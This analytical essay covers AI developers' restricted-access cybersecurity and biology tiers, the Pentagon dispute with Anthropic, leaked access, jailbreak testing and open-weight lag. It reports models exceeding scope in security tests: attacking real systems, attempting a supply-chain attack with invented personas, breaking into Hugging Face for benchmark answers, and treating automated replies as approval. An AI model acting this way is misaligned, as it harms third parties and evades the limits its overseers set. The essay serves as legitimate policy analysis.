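But the sanctions reached well beyond the government version. A penetration tester who dislikes Anthropic's terms can complain or go elsewhere, whereas Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Anthropic said that more than 100 of its business customers had contacted it with worries about the sanctions. It estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. The injunction prevented much of that damage. Anthropic could also afford to resist, whereas a start-up with one large government contract might have given in before the deadline. Anthropic raised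 $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Accepting the department's terms might not have ended the dispute either. The government told the court it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral judgments, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the sanctions. A customer with that fear will eventually ask how the developer trains the model, because a model can still refuse tasks that the contract permits.

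### When identity is not in doubt

In the cybersecurity programmes, verification helps the developer tell defenders from criminals posing as defenders. Anthropic did not need identity documents to know that it was dealing with the Department of War. Instead, the department ran a long background check on Anthropic. OpenAI's offer to state and local offices is closer to the cybersecurity programmes, since a developer still has to confirm that an account belongs to a small town's government and that nobody has stolen the login.

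When a national government wants to use a model, the developer has to ask whether the use is lawful and, if so, whether to support it. Documents help less here than in penetration testing because people under surveillance have not consented to it. The legal reasoning behind an intelligence programme may also be secret.

Anthropic's criteria for exceptions therefore mostly concern the institution. Its legal powers and overseers are reasonable to check, but they only weakly indicate how it will use the model in a particular case. They can also change during the contract. A new administration may interpret the same powers more broadly, and a developer that cannot see the prompts would have to rely on news reports to find out.

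### Who should decide what is acceptable?

One argument for letting elected governments set the limits is accountability. Decisions about war and surveillance affect everyone, and voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company's rules also reflect the views of its managers, who might one day be less scrupulous than Anthropic's or have different politics. People who like Anthropic's two bans might object if another supplier refused to let the military use a model to defend an ally.

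On practical grounds, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also supported the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a company takes the business but keeps some of the control. It is hard for commanders to plan around a tool whose limits are open to argument.

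This argument is persuasive about limits that depend on the supplier's judgment in the moment, but less so about a fixed limit that both sides agree on in advance. Armies already use equipment that cannot do everything, and a commander who knows that Claude cannot be used for autonomous killing can plan to use something else. The two bans would cause the most trouble in borderline cases, where a clearer definition might have helped more than removing them.

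Anthropic replies that, for surveillance, "lawful" is too low a bar when the law predates the technology. Suppose an agency lawfully holds scattered records on 100 million people, and an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling everyone would take about 50,000 working years, so nobody would try. If a model could build each profile for a dollar, the whole job would cost $100 million. Each step might be as legal as before, but people would have lost a protection that came only from the cost of labour, and Congress may never have considered whether to replace it.

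Lawmakers can fix such gaps, but they usually take years, while developers release new models every few months. A supplier can act faster by writing a ban into its next contract, which is a good argument for a temporary limit. It is a weaker argument for a permanent one, because if Congress considered AI surveillance and decided to allow some of it, the gap would be closed and Anthropic's objection would rest only on its values.

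Autonomous weapons raise a different issue, because a use can be legal and still be beyond what the model can do. The developer has expertise in judging this, but the department and outside cloud companies also test each Claude model before approving it for operations. Good tests can let the military discover for itself that a model is unreliable. But if the tests are poor or rushed, the developer's refusal may be the last check before a mistake kills someone.

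When a company refuses a use, the government can also still buy from another supplier, as Amodei acknowledged when he offered to help with the switch. This answers the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military, as long as another capable supplier will accept the work. But in that case, the refusal mostly changes who does the work. If every leading developer refused the same use, the military would have no equivalent product to buy, and the companies together would have something much closer to the veto Hegseth complained about.

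## Does the boundary hold, and is checking the customer enough?

Unlike the Department of War, most customers have to prove who they are. The protection around a permissive tier can fail in four ways. The developer can approve the wrong person. Someone can share or steal an approved account. An approved firm can pass the capability on to its own customers inside a product. Or the model can exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer, which no check on the customer would prevent.

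### Mistaken approvals

OpenAI admitted to a technical fault in how it verified individual members of Daybreak Blue, the entry tier of its cybersecurity programme. It corrected the fault, withdrew access from the affected accounts and apologised. Members could reapply under the current rules, but OpenAI did not guarantee to readmit them. In its notice, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification or only meant that honest members had been checked improperly.

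The harm from a mistake like this depends on what the account unlocks. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue access removes the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model can still refuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an internal OpenAI test of how often models at each tier completed requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

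On these requests, an impostor would therefore have gained very little from Blue access and almost everything from Red. If completion rates measured harm, *k* from the invented example would be about 1.3 for Blue and 63 for Red. Completion rates are a rough substitute for harm at best, because OpenAI ran the test itself, a completed request is not a successful attack, and the test left out work that Blue is meant to make easier, such as analysing malware. But the gap is wide enough to justify a light check for Blue and a much heavier one for Red. It also means that wrongly admitting someone to Blue will do more harm if OpenAI carries out its plan to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue members.

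### Leaked access

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group belonged to a private Discord channel where members gathered information about unreleased models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune (2026) added that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and that it still had access when Bloomberg published.

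Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The wording suggests Anthropic learned of the problem from the report rather than from its own monitoring, though the company did not say so.

Anthropic itself had chosen the few dozen organisations in Project Glasswing. If Bloomberg's account is right, that selection did not keep the group out, because it got in through a supplier rather than a customer. The group seems to have been more curious than malicious, and it showed a journalist what it had. Criminals would have kept quiet, so the number of publicly known cases is a minimum.

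Developers can make leaks less likely or less useful, but each control addresses a different kind of leak. Daybreak's hardware keys protect individual members against stolen passwords and fake sign-in pages. A member who has lost every key must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery code, which gives the account's owner time to notice if someone else has started the recovery. The keys do not stop an intruder from taking over a computer after its owner has signed in.

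Software that calls a model directly usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Restricting access to approved networks makes a stolen API key much less useful, because the developer rejects requests from anywhere else. This would stop a thief who found the key in a leaked file and tried it at home, but not a dishonest employee in the office or an intruder who controls a machine on the customer's network. A supplier's environment, like the one in the Mythos Preview case, might also be on the approved list.

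Expiring keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a key is stolen at a random point in its life, one that lasts a year will work for another six months on average, and one that lasts a day for another 12 hours. But the thief may be able to steal the replacement too, and some attacks take less than a day. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to take over a simulated company network, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. A daily key would usually have expired before GPT-6 Astra finished, but GPT-6.2 Astra could often have finished in time.

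None of these controls shows what an insider is doing with the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most permissive model, OpenAI added monitoring designed for cybersecurity work and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The Vanguard USA reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. If the feature does what its name suggests, it helps OpenAI avoid the situation at Anthropic, where some cybersecurity customers have fewer blocks and no records are kept.

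### Capability inside a product

In August 2026 Anthropic began running Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, on Mythos 5. Any Enterprise customer could use the tool once an administrator switched it on. Anthropic was also helping security companies build the model into products for hospitals, utilities and banks. People who use these products get some of the benefit of Mythos 5 although Anthropic has not vetted them for direct access.

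Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to steer it. Claude Security returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity, confidence rating and suggested fix. Customers who want help applying a fix get it from a model they could already use. A person has to approve every patch.

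These limits stop the user from asking Mythos 5 for an exploit, or for the next step after a break-in. But a list of flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and so can a patch, since attackers study patches to work out what was wrong. Anthropic says the tool is for code that the customer owns, but a scanner may have trouble telling who owns the code. A company's repository often includes open-source components that thousands of other companies also run, so even an honest customer's scan can find a flaw that affects them all. A dishonest customer gains only the flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Anthropic's public models miss, because the public models can already search source code for vulnerabilities.

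OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its Daybreak Cyber Partners, which include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI says that approved partners do not pass their access to the underlying model on to customers. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include identity checks, a defined scope for testing, logging and human oversight. OpenAI vets the partners, who have to make sure that their customers own the systems they want tested.

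A product can therefore be safer per user than an account and still create a larger single point of failure. A stolen account helps one thief or gang, but if a partner's product accidentally let users give the model their own instructions, every customer would have the restricted model at once, including any who had signed up for that purpose. Anthropic says it and its partners check that the model stays within its intended task.

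### Models that exceed their instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is about as trustworthy as a customer can be. Developers let it test their models with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off so it can measure what the models can do. In July 2026, some of those models attacked real people and organisations during a test, although nobody at AISI had asked them to.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the models live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

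In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

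The test conditions made this more likely. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go outside its scope to solve the challenge. The task named the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but as OpenAI (2026) points out, AISI had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. These mistakes only partly explain the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to finish properly. One agent also left accounts and instructions in public, which later agents found and used, so nine runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this independently.

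A second accident that summer had a simpler cause. Irregular, the company behind the benchmark in Anthropic's tier test, was running OpenAI models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. A penetration tester who mistypes a client's address could cause the same kind of accident, even with a valid contract and a clean background check.

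AISI then studied the problem more safely, using simulations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models in which other AI models simulated the internet. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target depends on. In each of 100 scenarios, the model faced a difficult hacking challenge with an in-scope target, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

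The pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal. The researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49, or 8%. Any customer can add that sentence for free, but that rate is still far too high for an agent connected to real systems.

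In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking makes a model safer if a person reads the question, so customers who leave Astra running overnight lose most of the benefit.

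Neither AISI test measures how often models do this in customers' ordinary use. The July runs involved real targets but only one challenge, which was partly faulty. The later scenarios were varied, but the researchers wrote them to provoke the behaviour, and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Public users also face classifiers designed to block such attacks. A Daybreak Red or Red Team Access member is closer to AISI's position, with fewer blocks and difficult attack work to do, though the developer's monitoring and the customer's own controls would still apply.

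Other tests suggest the problem extends beyond one scenario. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's findings that every model it tested sometimes took an out-of-scope or prohibited action in its cybersecurity evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one in 12.6% of tests. In ordinary coding tasks, which are closer to what most customers do, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though the rates were low.

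### OpenAI's scope tests

OpenAI measured the same kind of behaviour and got a very different result for Astra. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models with reduced refusals when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the solutions to a benchmark. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and a chance to leave its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results, which appear here beside AISI's.

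| Share of runs out of scope | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol on OpenAI's test and much worse on AISI's, but both results can be accurate. Astra may have learned not to repeat the behaviour that embarrassed OpenAI in July, but not the general rule that it should leave other people's systems alone. The tests also count different things, since AISI's percentages cover only attacks that reached the final stage. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for using the 0% figure in its launch announcement and leaving out the independent findings, although OpenAI did describe them in the accompanying system card.

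The disagreement matters for judging GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI made from Astra and released to a few Daybreak Red customers in November 2026. OpenAI reported that, without its usual safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A rate that low implies at least about 1,300 runs, because a single failure in fewer runs would give a higher percentage.

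If the figure holds in real use, a security firm that ran the model 1,000 times would expect fewer than one breach of scope, compared with about 55 from the older model. The firm would still have a roughly even chance of at least one breach, and a single attack on a stranger's network could be serious.

However, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation built to resemble the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard USA. If the graded runs were similar, they would mainly show that the model had learned to pass that kind of test. Astra's 0.0% result did not predict how it behaved in AISI's scenarios. The most useful next step would be for AISI to run its supply-chain scenarios on GPT-6 Cyber.

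### The public version as a way in

An attacker has no need to fool the vetting staff if they can get the abilities of Mythos 5 by defeating Fable 5's classifiers.

At launch in June 2026, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's cyberattack evaluations, although those evaluations did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. An outside partner tried harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of them, and that the partner rated its safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. But each attempt was a single message, and developers are most likely to have prepared for publicly known techniques.

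Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had 400 turns for each task and could go back and try again when Fable blocked it. Fable resisted it better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the live system on more complex and realistic ones. That seems to imply that some jailbreaks succeeded on the simple tasks.

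The bug bounty mentioned earlier found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but it can't show that finding one is impossible. If testers came across them at random, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be consistent with an average of one every 330 hours or so, and a popular model's attackers can put in far more time than that. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, which also suggests that attackers could find one.

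Most of this evidence dates from the launch. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology blocks, and attackers have had months to practise, so Fable's safeguards could now be stronger or weaker than they were in June. In Anthropic's October benchmark, the public safeguards blocked all 50 attacks, but the model was Opus 5.5 rather than Fable, and the attacks were undisguised, which made them easier to block.

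### How long exclusion matters

Someone who can't get into a permissive tier or trick the public model can wait for a downloadable model to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. In its internal tests through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

AISI reached the estimate by matching each open model to the older closed model that performed most like it. On 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a longer simulated attack of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*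 treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and says that the test set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, separately assessed GLM-5.2's general abilities and found them similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. That gap fits AISI's range, though CAISI's assessment covers much more than hacking.

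The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run of the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. The models' own refusals hardly slowed AISI down.

If the same lag applied to later models, the abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, would have reached downloadable models between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this. Those two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that it had measured, and its estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

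The best models have also improved since July. AISI had hardened the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over, and had planted no route for an attacker to find. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, in September Astra could take over a network that OpenAI's best public model could not take over in July. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would catch up with Astra between January and April 2027.

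Excluding people from the permissive tiers is therefore still useful when the lag is short, but each exclusion works only for a limited time. As long as closed models keep improving, people outside those tiers stay several months behind, and defenders inside them can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders make the repairs. Repairs appear slow, since only about 4% of the flaws in the public ledger of Anthropic's findings had a fix in November.

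The lag also affects how much harm a leak can do. A stolen account for a newly released model gives an attacker abilities they could not get anywhere else, but six months later the same account may offer little more than a free open model does. Developers could reasonably apply their strictest controls to the newest models and relax them as open models catch up. OpenAI already does something like this by requiring extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

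Defenders can use open models as well. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, it ran into the guardrails on US frontier models and used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

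## Have the defaults stayed strict, and is the demand satisfied?

The guardrails that Hugging Face's investigators ran into in July were fairly new. In February 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.6, which had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests, according to a later comparison by Anthropic. By October, the safeguards on Anthropic's public models blocked most cyber work, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat. Between those dates, the defaults tightened and then partly relaxed, while the permissive tiers kept growing.

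| 2026 | Developer | Default tier | Permissive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Opus 4.6: no cyber blocks; narrow block on bioweapons questions | Case-by-case exemptions from the biology block |
| February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex: suspicious traffic goes to the weaker GPT-5.2 | Trusted Access for Cyber opens, with an ID check |
| April | Anthropic | New cyber safeguards planned for the next Opus model | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations |
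| April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4: cyber safeguards continue | Expansion to thousands of people; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the top tiers |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5: withholds a working exploit | GPT-5.5-Cyber for a few defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Anthropic | Fable 5: cyber and most biology requests go to Opus 4.8; fallback in under 5% of sessions | About 150 more organisations; Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards |
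| August | Anthropic | Fable 5: about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: completes 1.5% of advanced attack requests | 2.0% with Daybreak Blue; 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red |
| September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1: may look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits; professional biology still goes to Opus | First life scientists get Mythos 5.1 |
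| October | Anthropic | Public models block most cyber work | Three cyber tiers, the lowest open to individuals |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: standard safeguards, even for Blue members | GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers |

The biology entries all concern Anthropic because OpenAI gives biologists a separate model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Anthropic's defaults are clearly stricter than they were in February but looser than in June. How much the loosening matters depends on what Anthropic stopped blocking.

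### What Anthropic relaxed

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier that screens biology requests to Fable 5. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted content from blocked content, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable again answered most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

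Most of this change corrected errors that Anthropic had made on purpose. It had blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. If every dangerous or dual-use request still triggers the new classifier, the size of the fall implies that at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved harmless questions.

A smaller part of the change did loosen the default. Anthropic blocks some questions that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, and the update reduced that margin, so a weapons question now needs less disguise to pass as a medical one. The retrained classifier may be accurate enough to compensate, and Anthropic said it had checked that harmful and dual-use research would still "generally trigger" it. But Anthropic didn't publish how often the classifier missed harmful requests before and after the change, and only that comparison could show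 whether the default became easier to misuse.

The fallback model for blocked biology questions had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. A blocked biologist probably gets a better answer as a result, and so does anyone else who sends the same question. A default can become more helpful this way without any change to the classifier.

The September change to the cybersecurity default went further, because it lets users have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, which Anthropic had deliberately restricted. Anthropic still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to its Opus models. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

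Anthropic presented this as a reduction in false positives. A developer can reduce false positives by building a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, or by deciding to allow something it used to block. Anthropic did both and did not say how much of the 60% came from each. In June, it had listed its models' skill at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities among its reasons for the classifiers. An attacker who has stolen a company's source code may now be able to search it for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit with another model.

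The relaxed default is still stricter about exploits than it was in February. But Fable 5.1 is a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, so an unverified user looking for flaws in source code probably gets more help from Anthropic's public model now than at the start of the year.

For the same reason, the October claim that public models block most cyber work should be read narrowly. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic's list of tasks those models still do, including reviewing code, patching known problems, sorting security alerts and finding vulnerabilities in source code the customer owns. Those tasks may be nearly all the security work an ordinary programmer does. The claim is much more accurate for attack work, since the public safeguards stopped every simulated attack in Anthropic's own benchmark.

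OpenAI's default is harder to follow over time because the company tested different models in different ways. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. If OpenAI had relaxed those restrictions for everyone, its public models should have become more willing to help with attacks. There is little sign of this, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of advanced attack requests with its standard safeguards in August. But OpenAI gave no score on this test for an earlier public model, so it is unknown whether the default has become stricter or looser.

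### More people, and more removed for some of them

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in sectors such as healthcare and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic also said it would expand its verification programme to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities. It carried out that plan in October with three access tiers, and opened the lowest tier, Defense Access, to qualifying individuals such as bug hunters and open-source maintainers.

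Anthropic has not said how many people have access, but its seat limits can be used to estimate a rough maximum for the old Glasswing group. Those members moved to Specialized Access, which allows 25 users per organisation. Two hundred organisations would have at most 5,000 users, assuming that Anthropic applies the limit to them and has admitted no other organisations. Defense Access has no default limit on users, so it could grow much larger.

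OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety*, written for the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, that it wanted very few users to need Trusted Access for Cyber. It planned to judge single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so that one suspicious question wouldn't get a user blocked from everything. By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In November it still gave the number of security professionals in Daybreak as "thousands", according to The Vanguard USA, which is too vague for outsiders to tell how much the programme grew in between.

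Membership also leaves out people who benefit indirectly. In June, OpenAI began letting security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A hospital that buys such a product may never apply to OpenAI.

OpenAI has both admitted more people and removed more safeguards, but mostly in different tiers. It removed very little protection against advanced attack requests for the larger Blue tier, and much more for the smaller Red tier as the year went on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model in May, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in its test. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the top tier's model in August, completed 95.0%.

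One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A thief could use such a program to get into someone's accounts, and a penetration tester might use it to show a client the risk. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. OpenAI said the newer model's higher completion rate addressed complaints from security researchers, who already had special access but still met persistent refusals from the earlier model.

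The models in the top tier have also become more capable, so its members now get a better model than the public does, as well as fewer refusals. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. In November, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), while ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

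Anthropic, by contrast, lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for the organisations it admitted in the spring, but an individual who joins now gets Defense Access, which still blocks most attack work. The October expansion therefore loosened access less than the number of members alone would suggest. However, even the entry tier now includes Mythos models.

### Three explanations for one timeline

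The developers say that permissive tiers made strict defaults practical. If so, new restrictions should tend to come with a way for honest professionals to get around them, and pressure to loosen a default should fall once the people it blocks can apply for access.

The timing fits well. OpenAI launched rerouting and trusted access together in February, and customers whose accounts were affected by the safeguards could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme. In April, Anthropic also said that an upcoming Opus model would carry new safeguards, and it promised, in a footnote, a verification programme for security professionals whose legitimate work those safeguards blocked.

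Biology fits the developers' explanation less well. Anthropic blocked nearly all of it in June, when its access programme for biologists was still a plan, and the first participants joined only around the end of August. The strict default therefore lasted almost three months without a working tier. The promise of one may have helped, because a biologist who expects access in a few weeks has less reason to leave. The August changes were also mainly for patients, students and doctors, for whom nobody had planned a tier. This roughly matches the developers' explanation, since people with no other route to access would keep pressing for a looser default.

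A less comfortable explanation is that permissive tiers widen until they become the norm. If so, work that first required approval would later become available to everyone, and developers would admit more people on easier terms. The clearest example is vulnerability search, which Anthropic offered at Mythos level only to selected defenders in April and put in its public model in September. OpenAI has announced similar steps within its tiers. It plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber from selected customers to all of Daybreak Red, and it wrote in May that it expected access to broaden as verification and monitoring improved.

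Other evidence counts against this explanation. Anthropic still keeps exploit writing and penetration testing out of Fable 5.1, and the public and Blue versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refuse nearly all advanced attack work. Some entry requirements have also become stricter. OpenAI made hardware keys compulsory for individual members from September. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop allowing API keys even for Defense Access. A company that wanted its permissive tier to become the default would have little reason to add these requirements.

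If rising capability drove both changes, safeguards and tiers should appear when models reach a certain level of skill, whatever each developer thinks about the other. OpenAI's own tests support this. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that its models' success in capture-the-flag contests (hacking exercises with a hidden target) rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In response, OpenAI prepared new safeguards and a trusted access programme at the same time. Starting with GPT-5.2, it had also begun training its models to be safer in cybersecurity before the programme opened.

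Anthropic followed a similar sequence. It had no cyber blocks on Opus 4.6, found that Mythos Preview was far better at hacking, and then began building both classifiers and tiers. Capability explains the timing better than either of the other accounts. It explains less about the form of the response, because a developer with a dangerous model could also have withheld it entirely or released it with strict safeguards for everyone.

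Rising capability could also have forced the developers to tighten the defaults, while the tiers kept customers from leaving over the stricter rules. In that case, the tiers could still gradually become the norm over several years. Even with a perfect record of 2026, nobody could tell what Anthropic and OpenAI would have done without tiers, because both adopted them within a few months of each other, just as their models improved sharply. A useful comparison would need a developer with an equally capable model, similar customers and no permissive tier.

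The closest case to such a comparison is a restriction that has no tier. In June, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling users when the limit applied. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, according to Fortune (2026), but did not announce plans to remove it. Neither of its access programmes covers this kind of work. The case suggests that a developer can keep a strict default without offering exceptions, at least when it annoys few people. There are more cybersecurity and biology customers, and nobody knows whether Anthropic could have refused them all for as long.

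### Honest users who are still blocked

A fallback rate below 5% of sessions is an average over all users, so the rate in any one profession could be much higher. If 2% of users work in security and the classifiers interrupt every one of their sessions, the overall rate could still be about 2%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that month that its safeguards could block legitimate defensive work.

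Anthropic warns members that even after approval, they may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. It advises blocked members to check that an administrator has switched on access and that the task falls within the tier. Some of the remaining complaints may therefore come from faulty settings, and Anthropic could reduce these complaints by making the settings simpler.

Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access, the lowest tier, in two days and applications for Red Team Access in two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Qualified applicants get the lower tier while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days after approval.

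A two-day wait is quick for a planned project but slow for a company that discovers an intruder on Friday night and needs help before Monday. The company also can't easily predict which of its requests a classifier will block. Firms that applied before an emergency are better placed, but small organisations are the least likely to have done so, because they often have nobody whose job includes reading about access programmes. Anthropic does let its public models sort security alerts, which may be enough for the first few hours.

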